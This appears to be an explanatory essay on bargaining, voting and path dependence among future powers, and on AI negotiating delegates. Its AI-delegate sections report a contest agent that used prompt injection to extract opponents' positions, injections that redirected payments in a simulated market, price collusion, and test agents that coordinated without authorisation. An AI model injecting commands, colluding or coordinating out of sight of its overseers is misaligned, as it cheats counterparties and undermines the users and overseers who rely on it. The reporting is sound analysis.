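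Constitutions can protect minorities by putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. Goldstein and Salib cite the US Bill of Rights and the Senate, which gives small states more weight. But each such right works like a veto. If A had a constitutional right never to pay tax on its data centres, that right would protect A's lead just as a unanimity rule would.

Another approach is to reserve some resources for minorities. Forethought argues that a small share of cosmic resources could be enough to achieve a nearly ideal future according to some moral views. A small share would do much less for people who always want more. Minorities would also need the right to use their share as they liked, since the resources would be nearly worthless to them if the activity they cared about were banned.

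C could also trade votes. Suppose that under a second motion A would gain 5 units, B would lose 6 and C would lose 2, so it would normally fail. C offers to support it if A opposes the ban. Compared with no trade, A's result rises from 1 to 5 and C's from −30 to −2, while B's falls from 1 to −6. The total rises from −28 to −3. But if B would lose 40 units under the second motion, the same trade would benefit A and C while lowering the total. A might also start proposing bans it doesn't want, so that C has to trade for A's vote.

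### Moral public goods

The opposite problem can arise when nearly everyone wants something a little but nobody pays for it. Forethought's 2026 essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* examines goods that many people value for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. The economist Milton Friedman described the difficulty in 1962. Poverty distressed him, but he would benefit equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid.

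In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy for a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or for a shared good, such as flourishing civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own private good a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and nobody cares about anyone else's private good.

Suppose a galaxy used for the shared good is worth 1 to each person, and a galaxy kept for private use is worth 1,000 to its owner. If all one million galaxies go to the shared good, everyone gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much as from keeping their own galaxy. In general, if people value the private good r times as much as the shared good and N people all switch to the shared good, each gets N/r times as much as before, so they gain whenever N is larger than r.

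But each person can do better by free-riding, which means keeping their own galaxy while everyone else contributes. A free-rider gets 1,000 + 999,999 = 1,000,999, which is 999 more than they would get by contributing. So everyone has a reason to hold back, and everyone ends up with 1,000.

Forethought's more detailed model includes ordinary consumption. Each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

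Here x is the person's spending on basic goods such as food and shelter, y is their spending on private goods such as simulations, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good. There are 10 billion people and 100 trillion dollars, and every good costs a dollar.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Private goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
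| 10 billion equal owners, acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

People acting alone spend 400 dollars on basic goods, at which point another dollar of them adds only 0.025 to their utility, and spend the rest on private goods. When everyone acts together, an extra dollar from each person for the shared good raises 10 billion dollars in total, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility. This is more than a dollar of private goods adds, and more than a dollar of basic goods adds after the first 100 dollars.

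Coordination makes this difference only if at least 5 billion people take part, because each values the private good 5 billion times as much as the shared one. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible. A world with three dictators would therefore do almost as badly as one with a single dictator. If A, B and C each had one ruler, a deal between the rulers would turn each ruler's dollar into three dollars for the shared good, so they would fund it only if they valued it at least a third as much as their private goods.

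### Why Forethought favours taxes

A tax prevents free-riding because nobody can vote to exempt only themselves. In the million-galaxy example, a voter chooses between a law that makes everyone contribute, worth 1,000,000, and no law, worth 1,000. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax people for shared goods. It warns against millions of independent communities that cannot make each other contribute.

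The level of government at which preferences are counted also matters. Suppose 1 billion of the world's 10 billion people are nationalists in A who value a private good at 1, a benefit to their nation at 0.01 and a worldwide good at 0.0001. Cooperating among themselves brings each nationalist 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million, while a worldwide deal brings each 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. Broad democracy within A could then lead to generous spending on A and nothing for the rest of the world.

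Taxes also take money from people who don't value what it buys, so Forethought looked for a voluntary method. One candidate is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. One stubborn or confused person can block the contract if everyone has to sign. If only 90 per cent have to sign, each person may refuse and hope that enough others will. In an example with 1,000 people who value the shared good 1 per cent as much as the private one, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time.

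Larger populations don't always solve this. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.1 per cent as much, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. At 0.001 per cent, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would pay 1 dollar for a benefit worth 900. Advanced technology might also allow a new kind of free-riding, in which someone who expects to be asked for money alters their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. These results apply to particular contracts, and Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid earlier.

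Forethought's other hope is evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain huge numbers of beings who reason much as we do but whom we can never affect. If someone treats their own decision as evidence of what those beings decide, choosing the shared good suggests that many others are choosing it too. That person then has no reason to free-ride, and even a world dictator who reasoned this way might fund the shared good. But this works only for people who accept an unusual and disputed theory of rational choice.

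### Preferences that change the result

The argument for spreading power depends on what people want. If they spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods whatever the price, as many donors seem to do today, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth matters. Coordination also achieves nothing when everyone wants exactly the same thing, or when people have no values in common.

Spreading power without coordination can make things worse if people value each extra unit of private goods less the more they have. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are 300 units of resources and each person's utility is √x + 0.05g, where x is their private spending and g is total shared spending. A dictator spends 100 units privately and 200 on the shared good. If three people have 100 units each and can't coordinate, they spend everything privately. If they can coordinate, together they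 spend about 267 units on the shared good.

A dictator sometimes spends more on a shared good than a group with the same resources would, even when the group can coordinate. Suppose each person values each private unit at 1 up to 90 units and at 0 after that, and values each shared unit at 0.2. A dictator with 300 units keeps 90 and spends 210 on the shared good. If three people split the 300 units equally and act together, the other two match each unit a person contributes. That person gets three shared units worth a total of 0.6, which is less than the 1 they would get from a private unit. The three therefore satisfy their private wants first, which takes 270 units, and spend only 30 on the shared good.

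People may also agree on a bad goal. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving huge regions of space empty as nature reserves, which it considers worthless. It doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

The model takes the distribution of power as given. It gives a reason to value spreading power but doesn't show that any institution will spread it. In the million-galaxy example, a dictator who owned every galaxy and used them all privately would get 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion. If he shared them equally and everyone cooperated, he would get 1 million, which is a thousand times worse for him, even though cooperating is a thousand times better for a million equal owners than each using one galaxy privately.

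### The case for democracy

Goldstein and Salib explain why leaders might provide shared goods even if they care only about staying in power. They use selectorate theory, in which a leader needs the support of a "winning coalition". This coalition is about half the voters in a democracy and a small group in an autocracy.

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend in a country of 1,000 people. Spending them all on shared goods such as roads and schools would bring each person 5 units of benefit. If the leader needs only ten supporters, he can give them 100 units each, so he buys their loyalty and neglects shared goods. If he needs 501, he can give them only about 2 units each, so shared goods are the better way to win their support.

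Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this should change in the far future, but automating the work of soldiers and officials could change it. A leader may still need 501 votes to win an election, but if ten people control the machines that enforce the result, the leader may need only their support.

The right to vote also makes promises to redistribute harder to take back, so it can prevent a revolt, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. Goldstein and Salib consider whether AI could make revolt impossible, and reply that cheap, powerful weapons might strengthen citizens and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of wealth. Both are possible, but neither is very comforting, and a deal between rulers and rebellious AI systems might not include humans.

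Their argument from error correction is stronger. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. The ability to remove a leader becomes more valuable as the future gets harder to predict, and especially if a dictator could live for centuries.

Democracy can also combine what people know. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib concede that this matters less if technology makes individual predictions very accurate. Voters' mistakes could also stop being independent. If all 101 voters followed the same AI adviser, and it was right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

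*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the resource-curse argument to states that live off taxes on AI profits. Goldstein and Salib answer that the argument is based on states that own their oil or otherwise live on income from abroad. If citizens own the AI systems, the state depends on those citizens to pay their taxes. Even if one company owned all the AI, they think voters could simply expropriate it. That wouldn't be easy if the company's systems also ran the police, the army or the election.

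They also doubt that one institution could dominate the world and fix its values permanently, since no institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance. Elections and the separation of powers work against such dominance within a country, but they don't stop A, however democratic, from outgrowing B and C.

Letting AI systems vote could also undermine democracy. Copying an AI system is cheap, and its maker can shape its preferences, so whoever bought the most computing power could get the most votes. Voting power would then depend on resources instead of being equal for each person. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AI systems that only serve a particular human, limiting how fast AI systems can reproduce, or capping their share of the vote.

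The level of the cap could decide who rules. Suppose A, B and C again have 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the people, and AI votes are allocated by computing power, of which they own 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If AI systems have 20 per cent of all votes, C's side keeps its majority, with 52 per cent. If they have 30 per cent, C's side falls to 48 per cent and loses its majority.

### Whether strong actors would accept and obey

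No rule can bind A unless A joins. In the energy example, A would lose under one person, one vote, and C would lose under votes weighted by capacity. If this were their only decision, the only rules that would attract all three are those that make everyone better off, either by giving each a veto or by maximising the Nash product.

Majority rule becomes more attractive when the actors expect to make many decisions. Suppose there are three motions. In each, two actors gain 5 units and the third loses 4, and each actor loses once. After all three motions, everyone has gained 6 units. Under a unanimity rule, the loser would have blocked each motion. But if the same actor lost every time under majority rule, it would be down 12 units and would do better to leave.

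The actors also have to obey decisions they dislike. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) model sovereign countries that nobody can force to follow a vote. They find that unanimity is the best workable rule in a wide range of cases, which would help explain why it is so common. They point out that standard voting models have trouble explaining this because they assume that someone can enforce every decision.

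Weighting votes by strength is another way to keep powerful members from leaving. *Lit review of some international organisations* traces weighted voting to European great-power diplomacy, and majority voting to democratic philosophy. Weighted votes may persuade A to stay, but A has 60 per cent of the voting power in the first table, so it would have little reason to fear being outvoted.

How much a vote can take from A depends on what A would lose by leaving. Suppose membership brings A 3 units a year, and A values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now. Future years of membership are then worth 27 units to A, so it would obey a decision that took 10 units from it. If A grew so strong that membership brought it only 1 unit a year, those future years would be worth only 9 units, and A would ignore the same decision.

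## Testing whether AI negotiators serve weaker parties as well as stronger ones

In most of the cases so far, A, B and C bargained with equal skill. In practice, a strong actor can usually afford better negotiators. AI delegates could narrow this gap by making good negotiation cheap, or widen it if the best delegates go to whoever already has the most. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

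In the earlier case, where a war would destroy 40 of the three actors' 100 units, C gets 13.3 units more from a deal than from war and ends up with 25.3 if all the delegates are equally good (all figures for the three are illustrative). If C's delegate has half the bargaining power of each of the others, C gains only 8 and ends up with 20, which is what it started with. But a delegate's skill affects only how the surplus from avoiding war is divided. If A is immune to attack, C ends up with only 17.3 units even with a delegate as good as A's.

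### The case for cheap delegates

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how firms organise themselves. To use a market, people have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that others comply. AI agents could do all of this for very little money.

AI negotiators could help people who rarely negotiate. Someone who buys a house once a decade often faces a professional who sells houses every day. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an AI delegate could draw on millions of past transactions, giving every user the negotiating power of someone who trades frequently. The British research funder ARIA similarly hopes that agents will become people's "faithful representatives".

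Lower costs also create new problems. One is congestion. If applying for a job costs nothing, every delegate can apply for every job, and employers have to sort through thousands of applications. Another is price obfuscation, in which sellers make the true price hard to compare, for example by splitting it into fees. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question. (One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in how shopping agents develop. The chapter states that the views are the authors' own.)

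Even if AI delegates are cheap, they may serve some users better than others. For example, some delegates may run on stronger models, have more information about the other side, act more reliably in their users' interests, or operate on platforms their users control.

### Stronger and weaker models

The most realistic evidence on unequal models comes from *Project Deal* (2026), a market that Anthropic ran for its own staff. In December 2025, its AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got an AI delegate with a budget of $100, and the delegates haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 trades worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

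Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four versions, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, differences of 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

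Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the employees with Opus probably did not have better things to sell. But the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may partly reflect that Opus found better opportunities. Anthropic also sells both models, so it gains if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for.

The employees represented by Haiku don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the results without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so a larger experiment might still show that people can tell the difference. But in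 an ordinary market they would have only one result to judge.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. As a baseline, they had two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, bargain with each other. They then replaced one copy with a weaker model. Buyers using a weaker model paid up to 2 per cent more. Sellers using one got 9.5 per cent less on average, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. A 9.5 per cent price cut would take nearly half the profit on an item that costs the seller 80 dollars and normally sells for 100. These averages come from only 39 products, though, and the average price was about 1.4 million dollars, so a few expensive properties probably dominate them.

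Weak models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its user's budget about 12 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models conducted 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest models accepted a contract that would lose money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, mid-range models in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest in none.

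However, a better model doesn't always get a better deal. Liang and Xu tested models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against other companies' best models, the best Qwen model was the weakest seller, keeping 27 per cent of the gains. So C could lose more by choosing the wrong supplier than by choosing a slightly older model.

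The instructions about patience mattered even more. Liang and Xu told the delegates how much each side valued future gains, and these figures explained 90 per cent of the variation in the split produced by their design. Rubinstein's model treats patience as a fact about each party, but C can be desperate for a quick deal and still tell its delegate to behave as if it could wait. This would help C only if the others believed it, and C's losses from any delay would still depend on how impatient it really was. In the experiment, the delegates took about three rounds to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Because later gains were discounted, this delay lost them 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains.

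Evidence also suggests that current delegates don't fully use their users' bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human negotiators with four AI models in scenarios that included strong and weak alternatives to a deal. The models largely ignored this leverage. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models tended to concede more when their position was strong. The paper also reports that better models were not better negotiators, which contradicts the findings of both Anthropic and Zhu and colleagues. If delegates ignore leverage, weak parties may do better than bargaining theory predicts. That advantage would disappear as delegates learned to use a strong fallback, and most of the models in these experiments are now at least a year old.

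Giving everyone the same chatbot might not be enough either. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, general-purpose models and custom-built programs in the same bargaining games. The custom programs gained the most, by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. A could afford to build such a program for each important negotiation.

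Anthropic's experiment and Zhu's are both limited because they compared delegates only with each other, not with people who negotiate for themselves. Employees with Haiku might still have done better than if they had haggled in person or kept their old bikes. Delegates could therefore make weaker parties better off than they are now while also leaving them further behind stronger ones.

### Instructions and secrets

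Users can differ in skill even when they all have the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a lease and a job. The competition produced about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

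Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents instructed to be dominant got more from the deals they reached. This may favour strong parties, because A can do without a deal and C often can't. C therefore has more reason to choose a warm delegate and accept worse terms.

It is unclear how much a user's instructions matter with better models. In Anthropic's market, telling a delegate to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' initial asking prices. But Liang and Xu describe a 2025 experiment in which Imas and colleagues had different people use the same model and found that the delegates reproduced and even amplified the differences between users.

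The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, a technique that would not work on people. Its messages contained hidden commands that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then objected to any offer worse than what those positions showed it could get. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation tools.

Suppose C wants to buy chips that are worth 10 units to it and cost A 4 units to make. A price of 7 would split the gain evenly. If A's delegate gets C's side to reveal that it would pay up to 10, while C knows nothing about A's costs, A can hold out for 9 and leave C with a gain of 1 unit instead of 3. An actor with more computing power can also search for such tricks on a larger scale.

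Delegates can give secrets away even when no one attacks them. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers asked buyers for their budget early on, and many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Some then paid more than the listed retail price. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less, and got discounts up to nearly 9 percentage points smaller. So leaking secrets can hurt rich users too, but they can more easily pay for a delegate that doesn't leak.

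The agent with the best overall result in Vaccaro's competition prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards that kept it from revealing its plans to opponents. It did better than 93 per cent of the agents at claiming value, and its opponents still rated it highly.

### Whose side the delegate is on

A capable AI agent may still serve someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bowling-shoe" agents from "bring-your-own" agents, as MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* explains. A platform provides bowling-shoe agents to its visitors, as a bowling alley rents out shoes. These agents are convenient and fit the platform well, but the platform can tune them to steer users towards whatever earns it the most. Users bring the other kind from outside, so those agents are less likely to favour the platform.

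Suppose C can use either its own delegate, which has half the bargaining power of the others, or one from A that is as good as theirs. C would gain 8 units with its own delegate and 13.3 with A's, if A's were loyal. C should therefore use A's delegate unless it expects that delegate to give away more than 5.3 units, or 40 per cent of the 13.3. C would probably struggle to estimate this loss, since Anthropic's employees couldn't see any difference in fairness between delegates that got prices more than 10 per cent apart.

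Even a loyal delegate has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mainly cares about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, such as commuting time, schools and room layout. In Anthropic's market, one employee's delegate bought him the same snowboard he already owned. This difficulty might create a less visible inequality between users whose goals are easy to state and those whose goals are hard to state. A town that wants to preserve its way of life may not be able to explain what it would refuse to sell, whereas a company that wants profit can tell its delegate so in a sentence.

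### Who runs the marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where AI assistants bought meals and building work from AI agents representing businesses. All the customers and businesses were synthetic. In the larger version, 100 customers could choose among 300 businesses.

When the market showed an assistant the three businesses that best matched its request, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers. They did worse with ordinary search, and when the list of results grew from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. An assistant that can read any number of offers may therefore still depend on whoever selects them.

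Assistants accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and seldom chose the third, which gave the first a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If A, B and C all sold through such a market, A could use its extra computing power to answer first and win even if C's offer was better. If A ran the platform, it could do the same without extra speed by delaying C's messages.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but with some weaker models, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the cheating business. People with weaker AI delegates therefore depend more on the platform to keep cheats out, which gives its owner more power over them.

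These assistants didn't learn from experience, and a platform could easily make them wait for several offers before choosing. The size of the bias therefore reflects the design of this market more than AI delegates in general. This also makes control of the design valuable, since whoever has it can influence how large the bias is.

### When delegates collude

Delegates could also cooperate at someone else's expense. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), AI agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. According to the evaluation organisation METR (August 2026), hundreds of OpenAI's test agents coordinated without authorisation in July 2026.

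The danger for C is that A's and B's delegates will make a deal between themselves and offer C only the 12 units it could get by fighting. This becomes easier if the delegates can inspect each other's code, because the program equilibrium that could make A and B keep a treaty could also make them keep a cartel. If the same company supplied all three actors' delegates, C would also have to trust that copies of one model wouldn't coordinate in ways their users couldn't see.

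### Agreement on a text

Some AI systems help a group find common ground instead of bargaining for one side. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks one by combining the predicted rankings. The members then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

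In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Participants' views also tended to converge. The team replicated the findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

A preference of 56 per cent is a modest lead over human mediators. The participants also commented on drafts instead of arguing face to face, and nobody had to give anything up because of what they endorsed. Rivals with a lot to lose might misstate their opinions to influence the draft. Whoever runs the system also chooses the question.

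Agreement on a text also shows very little about power. A, B and C could all agree that everyone should benefit fairly from the new energy source in space, but A might take this to mean shares in proportion to capacity, and C might take it to mean shares in proportion to population. The outcome then depends on who interprets the text and who controls the power stations. C might also sign a text it considers unfair because its fallback is worse, so its signature doesn't show that it had much choice.

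A more ambitious idea is to simulate the whole negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions. Real negotiation is usually too slow and expensive, so an AI system could instead model each person's interests and simulate a bargain, or apply a rule that summarises earlier bargains. It would choose the method with the best expected result after accounting for the resources each one uses.

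Levine and colleagues use the Nash product as one measure of the result, so a simulated bargain would reproduce any inequality in the fallbacks. They require a contract to be free from coercion, which could rule out a fallback based on war, but then whoever sets up the simulation has to choose another. They also think actual bargaining is especially important in new situations where several parties need a definite agreement, which fits the situation of A, B and C well.

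### A minimum standard, a duty of loyalty and a mediator

A government could guarantee everyone a delegate of some minimum quality. This would work best against plain mistakes. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract doesn't lose money, which is much cheaper than a better model. The guarantee would do less about differences in skill, because strong parties can improve their own delegates in response. Suppose it makes C's delegate as good as the others, raising C from 20 units to 25.3. If A then pays to double its own delegate's bargaining power, A gets half the surplus and C drops to 22, which is still more than C had without the guarantee but wipes out most of the gain.

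A legal duty of loyalty could require delegates to serve their users and not the companies that supply them, much as lawyers must serve their clients. Breaches would be hard to detect, because users rarely know what a loyal delegate would have achieved. An inspector could copy Anthropic's design and run the same negotiation several times with different delegates representing the same side. If a company's delegate regularly got worse terms for users negotiating with that company, this would be good evidence of disloyalty. The inspector would also have to be trustworthy, because it would need to know the users' private limits. There is no court to enforce such a duty between A, B and C, which is a reason for C to keep its own delegate, even a weaker one.

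A neutral mediator could step in earlier, when the parties choose their delegates. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat this choice as a game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their example, two parties each choose between a good, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool shifts bargaining power to whoever has it. Whatever the other party does, the first does best with the cheap model, and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool. Each then gets a payoff of 3.90, whereas they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 with expensive models and no tool.

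If a mediator bans the tool, the parties still choose cheap models but get 4.62 and 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement because the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the first party gets more than the whole increase, and the second is slightly worse off. If the second party were C, the ban would have raised total welfare while taking away C's best tool.

Their other example shows that a mediator can be fairer. Two parties need to use the same format for their delegates' messages, but each does better with a different format. The payoffs are 5 and 3 in one format, 3 and 5 in the other, and −2 each if they choose differently. A mediator can toss a coin and recommend the result to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average. The mediator needs no power over the parties, but this works only because both badly want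 to coordinate, so it wouldn't stop A from taking something it could take alone.

### From household goods to states

The median price in Anthropic's market was 12 dollars. Its participants were volunteers and colleagues, and some told their delegates to be nice. States bargain for months over matters that could destroy them, and they can fight if the talks fail. None of the experiments let delegates fight, so the measured percentages can't be applied to A's and C's shares of the world.

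States would also supervise their delegates more closely. Officials would read a treaty before signing it and could ask several AI systems to look for flaws, which would catch many of the mistakes that weak models made. Close supervision becomes harder if negotiations involve thousands of linked clauses, or if rivals' delegates work so fast that waiting for officials puts a state at a disadvantage.

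Higher stakes would make some of the problems worse. Anthropic's market wasn't especially adversarial, but A would have good reason to spend heavily on extracting C's secrets or corrupting its delegate. The finding that people didn't notice a bad deal might also apply to states, because a state negotiates a particular treaty only once and can't see what a better delegate would have got. C could rehearse the talks against copies of the models A is likely to use, but it would need access to models about as good as A's and enough computing power of its own to run them without A watching.

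## Judging how long early rules last

A badly negotiated treaty does C less harm if C can soon renegotiate it. But some rules stay in force for decades after the circumstances behind them have changed, which is a form of path dependence. C should fight hard over small details now if the first rules after a multipolar transition will last in this way, but the details hardly matter if A can rewrite the rules once it is strong enough.

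### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a simple model of path dependence, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

On average, a draw leaves the share of red unchanged, so the expected final share always equals the current one. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, it then holds two red balls and one blue, and the expected final share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If the urn starts with fifty balls of each colour, the same draw raises the expected share only to 51/101, or 50.5 per cent.

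Suppose A, B and C start with 5, 3 and 2 balls, and each new ball is a unit of power that goes to one of them. All figures for the three are again illustrative. C can expect to end up with 20 per cent of the balls. A rule that gave C one extra ball at the start would raise that expected share to 27 per cent. If the urn already held 1,000 balls in the same proportions, one extra ball would raise it only to about 20.1 per cent.

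No ball leaves this urn, so early draws never lose their influence. In the real world, wars, inventions and deaths can erase what an early winner gained. How long a rule lasts therefore depends on both what builds support for it and what could remove that support.

### Four ways a rule can outlast its causes

The economist Brian Arthur used urn models in the 1980s to study increasing returns, in which something becomes more useful as more people use it or gain experience with it. He showed that a technology with a lucky early lead can win a market even if a rival would have been better in the long run. In 1990, the economic historian Douglass North argued that the same can happen with institutions, because they are expensive to set up and people take time to learn how to use them.

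Suppose A, B and C set up a panel to settle trade disputes. It is worth 5 units a year to them at first, and each year of experience adds 0.2. A better-designed panel would be worth 6 units in its first year and improve at the same rate. Switching makes them better off only in the first five years. After that, the old panel's experience adds more value than the new one's better design would.

Incumbents can also protect a rule by using their power to write later rules. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that path dependence is often stronger in politics than in markets, partly because winners can use their authority to tilt later contests in their favour. If A had 51 per cent of the votes for one year, it could pass a rule that nobody may change the voting weights without its consent. It would then keep its majority even if its capacity later fell to 30 per cent.

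Investments work differently, because they give people who had no part in making a rule a reason to defend it. Suppose a treaty opens A's market, and C spends 6 units on factories that are useless without the treaty. Ending the treaty would then cost C the value of those factories as well as its future profits, so C will resist harder. But if C cannot resist, A can threaten to end the treaty and make the factories worthless. Investments therefore make a rule last only if the investors have some power to defend it.

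Shared expectations can keep a rule going even if nobody has invested anything in it. Each driver keeps to the right because the others do. Similarly, a border along a river may last because moving it would reopen the question of where it should be. Such rules can be very stable, but can also change quickly once everyone expects them to. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in a single night in 1967.

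### Institutions that do not age or drift

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues list reasons why past governments did not last. Foreign powers attacked or influenced them, their leaders aged and died, new technologies favoured different values, and their own people or armies rebelled. The paper argues that institutions run by AI could remove all of these causes if one institution dominated the world. AI systems don't have to die, loyal AI soldiers wouldn't rebel, and no new technology could upset the order once people had invented all the important ones.

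Such an institution's aims could drift as its AI systems learned. To catch this, it could reload the original system, as an AI-enforced constitution would, or take a majority vote among several systems. If each of five systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. But systems built in the same way may make the same mistakes, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving them different backgrounds.

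A rule can last a very long time only if its yearly risk of collapse is extremely low. A rule with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For a rule to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk must be below one in a million.

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that an institution doesn't need to be this secure from the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then for another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and this chance halves in every later one, it has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, it would have only a 35 per cent chance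 of surviving ten periods.

Rulers would have more reason to try this than in the past. MacAskill points out that a ruler who expects to live indefinitely can want permanent power out of self-interest. Such a ruler might also design the next generation of humans and AIs to support the regime, and would then not need a police state. Longer lives alone might matter less than expected, though. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

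*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. Finnveden and colleagues think it is more likely than not that a society could last for a trillion years, unless it meets aliens, but they admit they can't rule out every source of drift. The blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls its author's earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He had argued that this century could set the course of the very long-run future, and that treatment relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

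The argument is also weaker for A, B and C than for a singleton. A singleton could stop values from drifting by halting research and growth, but a rival probably couldn't do this without falling behind. If C stopped growing while A and B grew by 2 per cent a year, C's share would fall from 20 to 11 per cent in 35 years. C could then remain independent only if defence was much easier than attack.

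### Settling space

MacAskill thinks defence may become that easy once people settle other star systems. Whoever holds a star system could then keep it indefinitely, and the first division of the stars would strongly influence who holds them later, even if the owners traded some. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Settlement could therefore start soon after a rapid advance in AI.

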